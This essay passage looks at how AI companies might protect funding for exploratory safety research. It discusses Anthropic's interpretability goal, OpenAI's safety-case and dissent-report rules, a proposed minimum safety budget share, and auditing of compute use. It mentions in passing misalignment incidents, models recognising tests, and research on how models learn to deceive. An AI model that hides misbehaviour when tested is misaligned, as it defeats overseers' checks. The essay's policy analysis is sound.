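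Anthropic has tried a milder requirement. Under the alignment goal that it retired in October, it aimed to use interpretability to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It was only moderately confident that it could, and warned that applying the tools to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. By October, interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments, and all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence.

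That fits Hubinger's prediction, although interpretability was already a priority at Anthropic and might have reached the system cards anyway. The goal also required staff to use interpretability tools but didn't set a level of understanding they had to reach, and Anthropic decided what counted as meaningful. A team could satisfy such a goal by adding a few pages of results to each system card, even if the results changed nobody's mind about the model.

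In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI made a broader attempt to require evidence by calling for structured safety documentation. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports that the documents should cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it. Someone outside the group that wrote the documents must then write a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond, and the documents then go to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run.

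Most of this is required work. Staff have to repair faulty training environments, keep records that nobody can alter, and answer urgent alerts within a time limit, or the run stops automatically. But the guidelines also call for some research. After a serious misalignment incident, researchers must run experiments to find out how the behaviour arose, for instance by removing parts of the training and seeing what changes. Employees can ask for samples from the misaligned model. OpenAI chooses the question for these experiments, but nobody can know the answer in advance, and the findings may apply to other models.

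The dissent report could also create work for exploratory researchers. If the dissenter points out that the whole safety case depends on the model not recognising a test, the training team might fund a study of whether it does, or it might just write two paragraphs explaining why it isn't worried. The reviewers decide whether that is good enough, and they all work for the company that wants to continue the run. OpenAI does make the senior leader of a run directly responsible for its safety case and counts this in performance reviews, so a careless answer could hurt that leader's review.

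Karnofsky's account of ASL-4, a standard that was out of reach and created no urgency, is the best evidence against making such requirements very demanding. A rule that required a full explanation of each model would probably have the same effect, unless the company's leaders were willing to stop. OpenAI avoids this problem by treating full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledging how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. But if a company can continue with the best argument it already has, it has much less reason to pay for a better one.

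A company could instead require each safety case to name the assumption its authors trust least, and promise to run an experiment that might prove that assumption wrong and publish the result before the next case. The company could keep this promise even if the experiment was inconclusive, and the promise would give researchers a claim on time and chips. A cautious manager could meet the requirement on paper by naming an assumption everyone already knew was sound, so the dissenter should probably choose the assumption. Even then, the requirement would fund only tests of existing arguments, so a researcher with a hunch about an entirely different danger would get nothing from it.

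### Fixing a share of spending

In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A minimum share doesn't require anyone to predict results, and researchers can change direction without the funder breaking its commitment. The amount set aside also grows with the company, unlike the amount OpenAI promised Superalignment in its 20% pledge.

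No major AI company is known to spend a third of its research budget on safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. To reach a third without using more research compute overall, Anthropic would have to increase its safety compute more than fivefold and cut its other research compute by 29%. In the same analysis, Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety work, the closest thing to a later version of the proposal from a leading company.

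But Bengio and his co-authors were talking about budgets, and the 6% covers only computing power. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't directly measure its total safety effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Suppose a company spends $80 million on research compute and $20 million on researchers. If safety gets 6% of the compute and employs a quarter of the researchers, it gets $9.8 million, or nearly 10% of the budget, which is still far below a third.

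A minimum share of compute could distort safety research. A manager who was short of the target in December would look for projects that used a lot of chips, and the easiest might be to rerun existing tests many times. A researcher who needs a year to think and a few small models would add little to the total. A minimum share of researchers' time would suit exploratory work better, but it would be harder to audit, because safety work is harder to separate from other work in people's schedules than in records of chip use.

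The company could also reach a third with required work alone. If monitored inference used 30% of a company's research compute, monitoring like OpenAI's would take about another 6%, as large a share as all of Anthropic's safety work in that July week. With filters, capability tests and automated searches for jailbreaks as well, the safety share could rise for years without any additional exploratory projects. The monitoring might be well worth having, but exploratory researchers would be no better protected.

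A framework could reserve part of the safety share for work that no framework or law requires. For example, a company might promise that a quarter of its safety researchers' time would go to such projects. Managers would then have a reason to label other work exploratory, just as they would have a reason to label other work safety under the simpler rule. The minimum might also become the target, as may have happened with Anthropic's security staffing.

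### Publishing and auditing the use of chips

Any fixed share has to be measured in a trustworthy way. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for all its computing power. The purpose is to slow AI development by limiting the compute that goes into improving models, but the same records could show how much goes to safety.

The scheme has four steps. The company first logs every job, recording the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, and who ran it. For research jobs, the log also includes the code, the data, and links to any other jobs it started. The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, using AI for some of the sorting and people for the rest. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimate of the error. Finally, an outside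 auditor verifies the figures.

The table gives Dean and Larsen's example of what a company might publish. The percentages are hypothetical, and the last column is inferred from their definitions.

| Use of compute | Share | Safety work it might include |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | None |
| Customer traffic that also feeds into training | 2% | None |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | Required work |
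| Capabilities research | 64% | Exploratory alignment research that also makes models more capable |
| Other research | 4% | Both required and exploratory work |
| Idle chips | 7% | None |

In this example, "other research" gets 4 of the 68 units of research compute, or about 6%. That is almost the same as Anthropic's July estimate, although the two may define safety work differently. But all 4 units could go to tests for the next Risk Report, or to open-ended work on how models learn to deceive. If a company moved all of this compute from the open-ended work to the tests, the number it publishes would not change.

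The scheme could also make some exploratory research harder to fund. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. This makes sense if the aim is to slow AI down, because companies would otherwise relabel their training experiments as safety. But early alignment research is often hard to classify. If an interpretability researcher learns why a model reasons badly, her colleagues may use the result to make it reason better. Under a cap, her project would compete for chips with the company's most profitable research.

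Westover and Sheffield want companies to be able to spend their remaining compute on safety. They treat jobs that use very little compute as negligible, so a researcher working with small models might be unaffected. Westover and Sheffield also suggest that if the rules prove too hard to apply, regulators could drop the exemption for narrow safety work, which would put even clear-cut safety research under the cap.

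A cap would free a lot of chips, but safety research might not get them. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is slowing down, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. (The 66% apparently includes the 2% of customer traffic that feeds into training.) Serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, which takes up more than two-thirds of the freed compute. Everything else, including filters, other research and idle chips, rises from 15% to 29%.

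The most useful part of the scheme for exploratory researchers is a small sample of project descriptions. Each disclosure would describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. Readers could then sort the projects into required and exploratory work themselves. If a tenth of this compute went to exploratory projects, about three of the 30 would be exploratory, but by chance the number could easily be zero or six. A year of fortnightly reports would contain 780 descriptions, enough to estimate the exploratory share of this compute to within about two percentage points.

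Small projects would still rarely appear in the reports. A study that used 0.01% of the relevant compute would have less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a year. Sampling some projects by researchers' time as well would help, since a person working alone on a hunch uses a lot of time but little compute. The company would also write the project descriptions, and almost any test can sound exploratory in a short summary. To check these, an auditor could ask whether a framework or law required the output and who was waiting for it.

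Auditors would have trouble with the totals too. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat. With additional measures, they think they could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, the error could be larger than the entire 4% for other research. An auditor might then be able to confirm a huge cut in a company's capabilities research, but not that the company had kept a small safety programme intact.

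No company is known to have adopted the full scheme. Anthropic's 6% is a partial trial, since it covers one week that the company chose and came out two months later. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor measures like this one. They could check, for example, whether a team's allocation fell in the month before a release, which a published total can't show. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on the speed of AI development, but his list of principles does not mention funding for safety research.

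Dean and Larsen suggest putting the first disclosures in the framework that California already requires, then moving them to financial disclosures or another channel where a false figure would have serious consequences. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if they could be liable for them. Anthropic now has such a channel. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has filed its S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. OpenAI would also have to file one if it went ahead with its planned IPO.

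American accounting rules require companies to report what they spend on research and development, but not how much of it goes to safety. A company that wanted to reassure its researchers could publish its safety spending too, divided into required and exploratory work. Investors would then see any cut to exploratory research, though some might welcome it.
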